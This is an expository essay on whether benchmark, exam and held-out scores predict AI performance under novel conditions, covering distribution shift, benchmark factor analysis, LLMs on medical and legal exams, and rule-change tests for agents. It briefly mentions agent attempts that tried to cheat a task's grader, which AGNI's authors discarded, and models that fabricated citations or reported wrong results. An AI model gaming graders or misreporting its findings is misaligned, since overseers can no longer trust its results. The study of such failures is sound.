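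The line is straight only on a stretched scale, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Miller and colleagues used the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If Φ⁻¹ stands for this conversion, the relation is:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

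The numbers a and b depend on the two data sets but not on the model. If a is 0.7 and b is 0, a model that scores 84% on familiar data scores about 76% on the shifted data, and a model that scores 97.7% on familiar data scores about 92%.

The fit was often very close. Among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the test. The figure was 99.6% for 219 ImageNet models on a similar re-creation. It was 98.4% for 162 models that classified satellite images, which researchers tested on images from later years, scoring each model on its worst region. Training a model longer or on more of the same data moved it along the line but not off it.

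This supports choosing the model with the best held-out score even for work in new conditions. But the line does not show how far accuracy will fall, because a and b are unknown until someone scores several models on labeled data from the new conditions. An examiner who has only scores from familiar conditions can often predict which model will do better, but not whether either is good enough to license.

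### Why models share a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory. Picture the examples of two classes as two round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions, where d is very large. A linear model separates the clouds with a flat boundary, and its accuracy depends on how far apart they are in the direction the model uses, relative to their spread σ. Now let the new conditions multiply the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also push their centers by β in a random direction. The researchers proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

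|Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) − (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy)| ≤ (β/γσ) × √(2 ln(2/δ)/d)

None of α, β, γ, σ and d depends on the model, so every linear model ends up near the same line, with slope α/γ. The term on the right limits the effect of the random push. This effect is small because a random direction in a space with very many dimensions is almost at right angles to whichever direction the model uses.

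The theory assumes that the shift does not depend on the model. D'Amour and colleagues analyzed the opposite case in a simple neural network. Two copies with different random features had indistinguishable held-out error, but a small shift aimed at one copy could triple its error and leave the other's almost unchanged. Miller and colleagues also say that an adversary who knows the models can break the line. A situation's novelty likewise depends on the candidate's method, so the line is least reliable in the most novel situations.

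The experiments are also compatible, because Miller and colleagues compared models whose scores on familiar tests differed widely, while D'Amour and colleagues compared copies whose scores were almost identical. In the classifier table, BiT beat ResNet-50 by 10 points on the held-out test and by 12 to 37 points on the stress tests. The held-out test correctly identified the better classifier but was almost no help in choosing among its copies. In the same way, a licensing exam can separate strong candidates from weak ones but miss the difference between candidates A and B, who know the routine material equally well.

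### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. One was Camelyon17, in which models look for breast cancer in tissue images and are tested on images from a hospital that did not contribute to the training set. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on the new one. The range remained wide after the researchers averaged ten training runs of each model, so random seeds alone don't explain it.

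The type of change also matters. When the researchers added ordinary random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs, the line explained only 44% of the variation. When they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the photographs, it explained 93%, as their theory predicts.

Spurious cues, which go with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere, can even make accuracy on shifted data fall as accuracy on familiar data rises. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports this inverse pattern on Camelyon17 and on four of five other data sets, among models trained with different seeds and for different lengths of time. A model that relies more on a spurious cue gains accuracy where the cue works but loses it elsewhere. Developers who keep only the model with the best held-out score can easily overlook this and may choose the worse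 model for the new conditions.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that a spurious cue combined with wrong labels in the training data can break the usual relationship between a model's accuracy on familiar data and its accuracy on unfamiliar data. In one experiment, the cue was the color of a handwritten digit, which usually matched its label. In another, with satellite images, the usual relationship returned when the labels were clean, or when training stopped before the model had fitted every mislabeled example. Real data sets often contain both wrong labels and spurious cues, so this is a practical concern.

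Developers might still predict failures if they had some unlabeled examples from the new conditions. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 1,444 models and 29 shifted data sets. It counted a method as effective if its predictions ranked the models in nearly the same order as their real accuracy did (a rank correlation above 0.7). Nine of the ten methods were effective on CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial damage, but none were effective on wildlife photographs from new camera locations.

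One of the better methods, which measures how often models agree with each other, had a rank correlation of 0.99 on the damaged photographs but −0.64 on Camelyon17. Agreement is probably misleading when several models have learned the same spurious cue, because they then make the same mistakes. Spurious cues also seem to explain failures on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which most blond people are women. Models confidently labeled blond men as not blond, and no method was effective.

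Yu and colleagues did not test whether held-out accuracy alone predicts shifted accuracy, so their results don't refute the line relating the two. But the methods they tested had more information than a held-out score and still failed on many natural changes.

### One factor behind the language benchmarks

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, and then answers questions on almost anything, so it is hard to say which conditions are familiar to it. Developers rely mainly on benchmarks in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming.

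Language models' predictions also depend on the random seed used in training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models trained with different seeds. Larger models became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did, and models agreed more on common words than on rare ones. Greater size may therefore reduce underspecification, at least for ordinary text.

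Safety behavior can vary too. In an extreme case from *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small model's harmfulness score after the same further training was 0.73 with one random seed and 0.82 with another. Some of that gap may come from randomness in how the model generated its answers.

Researchers have also studied how closely scores on different benchmarks correlate. They usually use factor analysis to look for a few underlying quantities that could account for the correlations among many tests. Psychologists have long used it on human intelligence tests, where one general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores.

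For language models, one factor explains a larger share of the variation in scores. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that it explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that the first factor explained 74.5% of the variation shared by twelve benchmarks, and 90% when each model was counted once instead of once for every setting. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because Zhu left out variation specific to single benchmarks.

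A strong general factor makes standard tests more useful. If one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in each of two benchmarks, their scores will correlate at about 0.75, even if one tests chemistry and the other programming. A buyer can then use a model's average on several standard benchmarks to predict its score on another benchmark fairly well.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made such predictions with a single capability number for each of 179 models. The number explained, on average, 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. It also explained 85% of the variation in the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people (on a logarithmic scale). Scores on one benchmark of difficult science questions explained 75% of that variation. This is evidence that standard scores predict performance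 on other work, though the models' makers may well have trained them for similar tasks.

### What the shared variation leaves out

Scores can correlate without depending on a common ability. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age. But in a class of ten-year-olds, shoe size would be nearly useless for picking the child with the best vocabulary.

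Size and release date are something like age for language models. Kearns found that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size, and a statistical model that separated size from capabilities predicted scores on left-out tasks better than one that did not. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the general factor. After adjustment for date, the factor's share of the variation in scores fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with only 96 model configurations the drop could be due to chance. In Krakauer's smaller sample, the share fell from 90% to 77%. Comparing models released in the same month is something like comparing children in a class of ten-year-olds, so a buyer who does this should expect the general factor to be less useful than the headline percentage suggests.

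Factor analysis can also find only the abilities that the benchmarks in the table require. If none of them includes a truly unfamiliar problem, even a very large general factor may not reflect how well models solve such problems. The factor can also change as models do. In Krakauer's data, it explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. The later group has only four models, so the drop is weak evidence at most.

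Haznitrama and colleagues came closer to testing novelty. They gave ten models puzzles based on psychological tests for people, including Raven's matrices, in which the solver works out the rule behind a grid of figures. The models' average over all the puzzle tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. But scores on the image version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the standard average and at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of unfamiliar visual puzzles.

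This looks like an ability that the standard benchmarks miss, but the samples are very small. The 0.87 correlation is based on six models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. If the 0.09 is based on all ten, its interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.7. The models also did worse with images generally, so the result may partly reflect how well they read pictures.

### When prediction and factor structure disagree

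Zhu mainly asked whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step use of software tools, measure something beyond general test-taking. Zhu fixed the hypotheses in advance and ran two checks, which gave opposite answers.

In the structural test, the four economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own after adjustment for release date. The predictive test left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation in the economic scores, while three factors explained 81%. The gain is small but probably real, since the confidence interval for the reduction in error excluded zero. It appeared with the statistical methods that fitted the data best but reversed with another family of methods. The three factors also predicted most of the other benchmarks better than the average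 did, so the extra information is not specifically economic.

The tests disagree partly because they require patterns of different strength. To count as a factor, a pattern has to be stronger than random data of the same size would produce, which is difficult with 96 rows. A much weaker pattern can improve predictions, so failing to find a second factor is poor evidence that the general factor captures everything useful.

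Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, found a sharper disagreement in data on more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks. They compared several assumptions about the abilities behind the answers. For each, they measured how badly it reproduced the correlations among questions and how well it predicted answers held out of the fit. The prediction score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

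| Assumed abilities | Misfit to the correlations (lower is better) | Prediction of unseen answers (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| One general ability and six unrelated specific ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| One general ability and six specific ones that may be related | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The assumption that fitted the correlations best was one of the worst at prediction, probably because it was flexible enough to fit chance patterns in the data. The assumption that fitted worst tied for the best predictions. Assuming one general ability gave good predictions, but adding a specific ability for each benchmark cut the rate of wrongly ordered pairs from 10% to 5%. Hardy and colleagues also found that larger models can do better on one benchmark but worse on another, a difference that a single score would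 hide.

Even the predictive tests use only existing benchmarks. When Zhu left out one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors. A benchmark for a new kind of work would have no related benchmarks among the predictors, and Zhu acknowledges that it would need an outside criterion. Researchers would have to compare its scores with how well the models do the work itself.

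## Language models that pass medical and legal exams

Professional exams seem like a ready-made way to judge whether a language model can do paid work, because regulators already accept them as evidence about people. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers, and put this at about the 90th percentile of test takers. That month, a Microsoft team led by Harsha Nori reported that GPT-4 had beaten the pass mark on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam by more than 20 points. Much of the press coverage treated these scores as a sign that software could soon replace lawyers and doctors.

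Eric Martínez, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed in 2024 that the bar ranking was too high. It compared GPT-4 with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom were retaking it after failing in July. Martínez put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays among first-time takers. Among people who had passed, it was at the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays. Its score of 298 was still high enough to pass in every state that used the exam, but it was weakest on the essays, the part that most resembles a lawyer's work.

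Newer models do much better on the medical exams. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 95.84% of questions correctly on MedQA, a public collection of licensing-exam questions. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam.

### What a pass leaves out

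Someone who passes the bar exam has usually spent three years in law school, dealt with anxious or angry people, and learned what happens when a lawyer misses a deadline. The exam can leave these things out because most people who take it have learned them anyway. This may partly explain why doctors' exam scores predict patient deaths and later sanctions against the doctors.

A language model learns the exam material from text, without that background, so an examiner can't assume that the untested skills come with the score. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. A law graduate working from memory might get a case wrong, but would hardly make up several, complete with quotations. (The lawyers may not have been using GPT-4.)

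The same separation appears within diagnosis. Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities* describes a study of 21 language models, all of which named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the relevant information. They did poorly at earlier steps, such as listing the diagnoses worth testing for. We would expect those skills to go together in a doctor.

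A model may also have seen the exam questions, or close variants, during training, which AI researchers call contamination. This resembles the theft of exam items, but the material is already public. MedQA has been available since 2021, and many question banks and study guides are online. Medical students also practice on question banks, but they read far fewer questions and forget many of them.

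Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually check for contamination by comparing scores on questions from before and after a model's training ended, or by writing new questions. Both methods can detect memorized questions, but they don't account for close variants, since a new question about a classic case may need only the classic answer.

### Replacing the right answer

Another approach is to alter a familiar question so that the familiar answer no longer works. Suhana Bedi, a researcher at Stanford, told PsyPost (*Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*) that her team tried this after most models struggled with administrative work and clinical decision support in an earlier set of 35 medical benchmarks. The team suspected that pattern matching was not enough for such tasks.

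In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. They then gave six models both versions of these questions and told them to reason step by step. They argued that a model that had really reasoned its way to the original answer would choose the new option when that answer was missing.

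| Model | Original questions right (of 68) | Altered questions right (of 68) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 (93%) | 57 (84%) | 6 |
| o3-mini | 65 (96%) | 54 (79%) | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 (88%) | 42 (62%) | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 (93%) | 40 (59%) | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 58 (85%) | 33 (49%) | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 (81%) | 29 (43%) | 26 |

The names in the middle of the table are uncertain, because the article's text gives the losses of 18, 23 and 25 to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini instead. The fall "from 80% to 42%" that Bedi and colleagues emphasize in their discussion is the result for Llama, the weakest of the six. The two models that lost least, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

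One objection is that the change makes the questions harder for anyone. It alters the clinical reasoning somewhat, although Bedi and colleagues say the reasoning stays the same. A candidate can answer an ordinary exam question by comparing the options and choosing the best one. In the altered version, the candidate has to reject every remaining option outright, including a sensible second choice. For example, the right answer to one of the original questions was "Reassurance". If another option had been a harmless follow-up test, a cautious doctor might well have chosen it once reassurance was removed. The original version is also easier because it displays the right answer.

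Experiments with students support the objection, since they found that questions tend to be harder when "none of the above" is the right answer. Guides for exam writers have long urged caution with that option. Bedi and colleagues tested no people, so we don't know how many of the 68 questions doctors would have missed.

The objection doesn't explain why the same change lowered one model's score by 6 questions and another's by 26. One of the ordinary models tied with DeepSeek-R1 on the original questions, at 63 right, but got only 40 of the altered ones right, while DeepSeek-R1 got 57. A model that depended heavily on seeing the right answer could therefore score as well on the original exam as one that did not.

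### Questions that punish habit

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people measured out water with three jars. They first solved several problems that all needed the same roundabout method: fill the second jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. Then they had to measure 20 units with jars that held 23, 49 and 3. The practiced method works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but so does 23 − 3. Most of them used the long method, while people who had not practiced it usually found the short one. On a later problem where only the short method worked, many of those who had practiced the long one got stuck.

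Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. Familiar features of a problem bring a practiced method to mind, which makes a better one harder to find. The pilots in the Dutch stall experiment had a similar difficulty when they were in the wrong frame.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 multiple-choice questions written to provoke such reasoning in language models. The set is called M-ARC, for Medical Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Some questions combine familiar cues with a fact that rules out the usual answer. In one, a patient on blood thinners has symptoms that suggest bleeding in the brain, but was born without a brain. Other questions leave out information the doctor would need, and 53 of the 100 offer the option of seeking more.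 A third type gives a test result near the usual cutoff for treatment, in a patient to whom the cutoff does not apply.

Five physicians took the test online, with a two-hour limit, and averaged 66%. The best of the models available in December 2024 were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and OpenAI's o1 at 48%. Three models adapted for medicine scored close to zero. When asked about measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, o1 made up a cuff for the forehead. When Kim and colleagues asked the same question 15 times, the models tended to repeat their wrong answers, so a user checking for consistency would often have missed the errors.

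Physicians beat every model by a statistically significant margin, but there were only five of them, and their scores varied enough that the average for doctors in general could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 81%. On 20 of the questions, most of the physicians were wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on nine of those and reliably wrong on eight.

It's also uncertain how many of the models' errors came from the Einstellung effect. M-ARC has no unaltered versions of its questions for comparison, as Bedi and colleagues had. Kim and colleagues tried to rule out ignorance as an explanation by requiring only knowledge that any medical graduate should have. They acknowledge that their expert reviewers checked whether the medicine was reasonable, not whether the questions measure Einstellung. They also say that doctors are unlikely to meet these questions in real life.

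### Whether the gap has closed

All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) reran M-ARC as part of a suite of 30 medical benchmarks. Across 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the average was 36.8% on M-ARC and 78.4% on MedQA, so M-ARC was still much harder for models in general. But the average includes many small models that few people would consider for medical work, so it doesn't show whether the strongest have caught up with the physicians' 66%.

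Some of the M-ARC researchers have since compared newer models with doctors on a different exam. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) had six leading models from late 2025 write difficult questions for one another in the style of specialist board exams. The final exam had 300 questions, and a search found no near-copies in public question sets. The models scored between 86% and 92%. On a sample of 90 questions, board-certified physicians got 85.6% right and the models 94.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

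The design favored the models somewhat. The models had written the questions and voted on which ones were valid, so a question that confused most of them was unlikely to be kept. The 94.4% figure counts a question as correctly answered if at least three of the six models got it right. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that strong models pass medical exams mainly by remembering the questions.

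The gap has therefore closed on newly written questions of the ordinary kind, but it is too early to say the same of questions with a misleading cue. *MedEinst* (2026), a benchmark that uses counterfactual cases to provoke the Einstellung effect, found that leading models had high accuracy on the unaltered cases but were still "severely susceptible" to statistical shortcuts. It is also unclear how the newest models would do on Bedi's altered questions. They would probably lose less accuracy than models did in 2025, since the reasoning models lost least then and nearly all leading models now reason in the same way.

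### Cases where the system has to ask

A multiple-choice question gives the candidate all the relevant facts and a list of possible answers, which a doctor seeing a real patient does not have. A study published in *Science* in April 2026 used real cases from the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and graded diagnoses made at three points between the patient's arrival and admission. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), a reasoning model from OpenAI matched and often outperformed the doctors.

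Microsoft went further by making the system gather the facts itself. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) uses 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025 because they were difficult and instructive. Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system being tested can then ask questions, order tests, or give a single final diagnosis.

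A language model with access to the full case file plays the patient and the laboratory, and reveals a finding only if the candidate asks for it. If the candidate orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the model makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the candidate was on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of these replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis. A second language model grades the final answer from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. Its grades mostly agreed with physicians' grades.

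Microsoft's MAI-DxO system has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The other two watch costs and check for mistakes. In one case, a patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3, working without the panel, settled on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong after $3,431 of tests and visits. With the panel, the same model asked about hand sanitizer early and reached the correct diagnosis for $795. The first attempt looks a lot like an Einstellung effect, which the panel overcame by forcing the model to question its first idea.

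In October 2026 *Science* published a later version of the work, with newer models and a second set of cases, 325 patients admitted to the hospital by an emergency department. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the journal cases and 80.3% of the emergency cases, compared with 36.1% and 46.8% for generalist physicians with reference materials, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. Most of the accuracy comes from the underlying model rather than the panel. GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9% of the journal cases right, according to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, and the panel made no significant difference to accuracy on the emergency cases. The software around a model, such as this panel, matters more in some other tests.

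The comparison is unfair to doctors in some ways. A generalist with one of the journal cases would normally call in a specialist. In the 2025 version, physicians could not look anything up and scored only 20%. All the patients were also ill, so the test doesn't measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a healthy person with a disease. But these problems can't easily explain a lead of 47 points on the hard cases and 34 on the ordinary ones. The lead is also strong evidence that models can apply what they know from exams to a task with no list of answers. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which consenting patients will use the system alongside their normal care.

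### Whether published cases count as novel

The journal cases would be poor tests of novelty if the models had read them in training. Nori and colleagues hid the 56 newest cases, from 2024 and 2025, from the developers until the system was finished, and most of these cases were published after the models' training data ended. The system did about as well on them as on the older cases. With only 56 cases, a score of 85% could easily be off by nine points, so a modest benefit from memory is still possible. The newer models in the *Science* version may also have had more of the cases in their training data. But even a large benefit from memory would not explain the gap between 83% and 36%.

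A model may still be able to solve a case it has never read with its usual method. The diseases in the journal are rare, and a family doctor may never have seen one, but a model has probably read descriptions of nearly all of them. Each case has a known diagnosis, which can be reached by asking questions, ordering tests and narrowing the list of possible diseases. Candidates also know that the patient has something unusual. For a language model, these cases mainly test broad knowledge and the ability to choose good questions. A few, like the hand sanitizer case, also test whether it can abandon a tempting first idea.

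MAI-DxO's results therefore don't contradict those of Kim and colleagues. A system can diagnose rare diseases better than doctors and still be fooled by a question about a patient with no brain. Rare diseases are novel to doctors, who rely on experience with patients, but a common complaint with one impossible detail may be further from a model's training data than a rare disease is.

### What an altered exam can show

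When a candidate's score falls after an examiner changes a cue, the candidate may have been relying on that cue, but the change can also make the question harder for other reasons. Suppose that replacing the right option with "none of the other answers" lowers a model's score from 90% to 60% and doctors' scores from 85% to 60%. The harder format could account for 25 of the model's 30 lost points, which leaves about 5 to suggest that the model depends on the cue more than doctors do. Without the doctors' scores, a reader might attribute all 30 points to the model's weakness.

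Examiners can find some faults in a model without comparing it to people by changing a detail that should not matter, such as the order of the answer options. Warner and colleagues did this and found that some models, especially smaller ones and Grok 4, were sensitive to the order. A doctor's answer should hardly depend on whether the right option is B or D.

The altered score isn't a measure of the candidate's true ability either. A hospital may want to know how well a system would do over a whole year, which depends on how often misleading cases come up. Suppose one patient in 50 has a misleading cue. A system that gets 95% of ordinary cases and 50% of misleading ones right would be right 94% of the time, while a doctor who gets 80% and 66% right would be right about 80% of the time. The system would do better over the year even though the doctor does better on the altered exam. The altered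 exam is more useful for deciding which of the system's answers a doctor should check, as long as someone can recognize the misleading cases when they arrive.

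## Changing the rules after a skill is learned, in people and in AI agents

Researchers can alter whole tasks, not only exam questions. They let a candidate become good at a task, change a rule without telling them, and measure how far performance falls and how quickly it recovers. Because candidates have already shown their skill under the familiar rules, a later failure is unlikely to come from a lack of basic skill.

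A classic example is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, from 1948. A person sorts cards by color, shape or number, and the examiner says only "right" or "wrong". After ten correct cards in a row, the examiner silently switches the rule, for example from color to shape, and counts how often the person keeps sorting by color. A sorting rule takes minutes to learn, and psychologists also wanted to know how rule changes affect skills that take years.

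### Experts under new rules

Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg published an experiment in 1989 in which expert and novice bridge players played altered versions of the game against a computer. By Sternberg's later accounts, both groups soon coped with superficial changes, such as new names for the suits, but deeper changes hurt the experts more than the novices at first, though the experts later recovered. In one of the deeper changes, the player of the lowest card in a trick led the next one, instead of the winner as in ordinary bridge. The psychologist Jennifer Wiley, in *Expertise as mental set*, describes the deeper change as one to the bidding, but reports the same outcome.

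A plausible reason is that experts plan several tricks ahead and rely on knowing who will lead, while a novice who chooses one card at a time has less to unlearn. The experts' larger drop does not mean that they became worse players than the novices.

In a 1991 study that Wiley also cites, accountants read about a tax law that disqualified certain standard business deductions, and the experts were less likely than the novices to apply it correctly. This is worrying for licensing, because tax law changes often and an accountant's license remains valid when it does.

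Chess gives a more favorable picture of experts. In *Inflexibility of experts--reality or myth?* (2008), Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave players problems with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. The familiar solution kept even experts from finding the better one, and lowered their performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. But the more expert the players were, the less it affected them. The results may differ from those in bridge because the rules of chess did not change in this experiment. Stronger players know more alternatives within the same game, while the bridge experts' extra experience all came from playing under the old rules.

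### Mental ability before and after a change

General mental ability is what intelligence tests measure in common, much like the general factor in AI benchmarks. In *Adaptability to changing task contexts* (2000), Jeffery LePine, Jason Colquitt and Amir Erez asked whether this ability matters more after a task's rules change. They had 73 undergraduates make decisions on 75 problems, and changed the rules that determined the correct decision after problems 25 and 50.

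Ability already predicted performance before the first change, and its effect grew afterward. Two personality traits became statistically significant predictors only after the change. Students who were more open to new experience made better decisions, as the researchers had expected. Unexpectedly, so did less conscientious students. The researchers traced this to the parts of conscientiousness that concern order, dutifulness and deliberation, not to ambition or self-discipline. Perhaps people who follow rules carefully keep following old rules for too long.

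The sample is small for such claims. A correlation of 0.3 among 73 people is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.5, so a trait can become statistically significant without its effect changing much. But in *Team adaptation and postchange performance*, LePine later found a similar pattern in 73 teams. Before an unforeseen change, differences among the members explained none of the variation in team performance. After it, teams with abler members did better, apparently because they reorganized their roles more effectively. An examiner who watched only the routine phase would have had no reason to prefer those teams.

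Jonas Lang and Paul Bliese came to a nearly opposite conclusion in *General mental ability and two types of adaptation to unforeseen change* (2009). They argued that a person's score after a change mixes several things, and they separated them with a growth model that has a break in it. In a simple form, a person's score on trial t is:

score = a + b × t + c × (1 after the change, 0 before) + d × (trials since the change)

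Here a is the person's starting level and b is how fast they learn the original task. Lang and Bliese call the immediate loss, c, transition adaptation. They call d reacquisition adaptation, which measures how the pace of learning differs after the change. People with higher mental ability had a larger immediate loss, but Lang and Bliese found no evidence that ability was related to relearning.

The table shows what this would look like for two invented people who both gain two points per trial, before and after a change on trial 10.

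| | Higher ability | Lower ability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on trial 10 if nothing had changed | 80 | 60 |
| Actual score on trial 10 | 60 | 50 |
| Immediate loss | 20 | 10 |
| Score on trial 15 | 70 | 60 |

The more capable person loses twice as much when the rules change but is still ahead on every trial. An examiner who ranks people by their loss will therefore prefer the less capable person, even though an employer who needs the work done should choose the more capable one.

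The studies still conflict. In the invented example, the more able person's lead shrinks from 20 points to 10, whereas LePine, Colquitt and Erez found that ability mattered more after a change. The tasks may have differed in ways that matter. A correlation can also rise while the lead in points shrinks, if the other differences between people shrink even more. The safest reading is that ability helps people perform well after a change but does not protect them from the initial drop.

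### Breaking what an agent takes for granted

AI researchers took up the same design under the name "open-world learning". In 2020, Pat Langley described the problem for autonomous agents, programs that pursue a goal through a series of their own actions. Around the same time, DARPA ran a program called SAIL-ON, in which agents played games such as Monopoly while testers changed the rules without notice. Many agents in this research had separate components for detecting, diagnosing and responding to a change. Diagnosis matters because different changes call for different responses. Tematelewo (2024) made this point about image recognition in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, and built a test from wildlife camera photographs that contain several kinds of novelty.

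Agents based on language models are harder to test this way because they have no fixed game. A terminal agent, for instance, does almost any kind of computer work by typing commands and reading the output. Two agents may solve the same task so differently that a change breaks one solution but not the other.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, therefore start from a solution that worked. Each of their tasks has a written instruction, an environment (the files, programs and settings on the computer) and a grader, a script that checks the result. Their method, AGNI (short for Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), changes only the environment, and OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 does most of the work:

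1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. The task stays in the pool only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 then reads the attempts, along with a reference solution, and lists the assumptions behind them. An agent may assume, for example, that it can save files in a certain folder.
3. For each promising kind of change, GPT-5.5 proposes five ways to break an assumption. It builds the best of them and writes an adapted solution for each.
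4. The adapted solution has to pass the grader, and the original one has to fail. GPT-5.5 then attempts the changed task eight times, and at least one attempt has to succeed.
5. Finally, GPT-5.5 checks that every successful attempt really dealt with the change. If any attempt tried to cheat the grader, the researchers discard the task.

Requiring that the old solution fail ensures that the change affects which method works. Without this requirement, many changes would be as irrelevant to the task as new wallpaper on a nurse's ward.

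In one task, the agent has to count the lines containing "ERROR", "WARNING" and "INFO" in some log files. The changed version stores the same text in a different encoding, which puts a zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search returns a count of zero without an error message. In one attempt, GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, treated the zero counts as suspect, examined the raw bytes, decoded the files and got the right counts of 4, 3 and 8. In another attempt, GPT-5.5 also treated the zero counts as suspect, but it repeated the search and reported that the words did not appear.

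### Measuring the loss

Singh and colleagues compare an agent's success rate in three conditions: on the original tasks, on the changed tasks, and on the changed tasks when the instruction states what has changed but not what to do about it. They define three quantities:

- adaptation gap = success on original tasks − success on changed tasks
- disclosure gain = success when told of the change − success when not told
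- recovery fraction = disclosure gain ÷ adaptation gap

On the tasks from a collection called Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 94.5% of attempts on the original versions and 61.9% on the changed ones, an adaptation gap of 32.6 points. When told of the change, the seven models recovered 71.7% of their gaps on average, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1%. If GPT-5.4-mini recovered the average share, its disclosure gain was about 23.4 points, raising its success rate to about 85.3%. At the ends of the range, the gain would be 19.3 or 26.8 points.

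Telling an agent about the change is like announcing the emergency to a pilot before a check flight. In both cases most of the performance loss disappears, so the agents usually had the skills to finish the changed task. Some loss remains, probably because some changed tasks are harder. The adaptation gap therefore overstates the loss caused by agents failing to work out what changed, just as a lower score on altered medical questions can partly reflect a harder format.

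### Who kept their success

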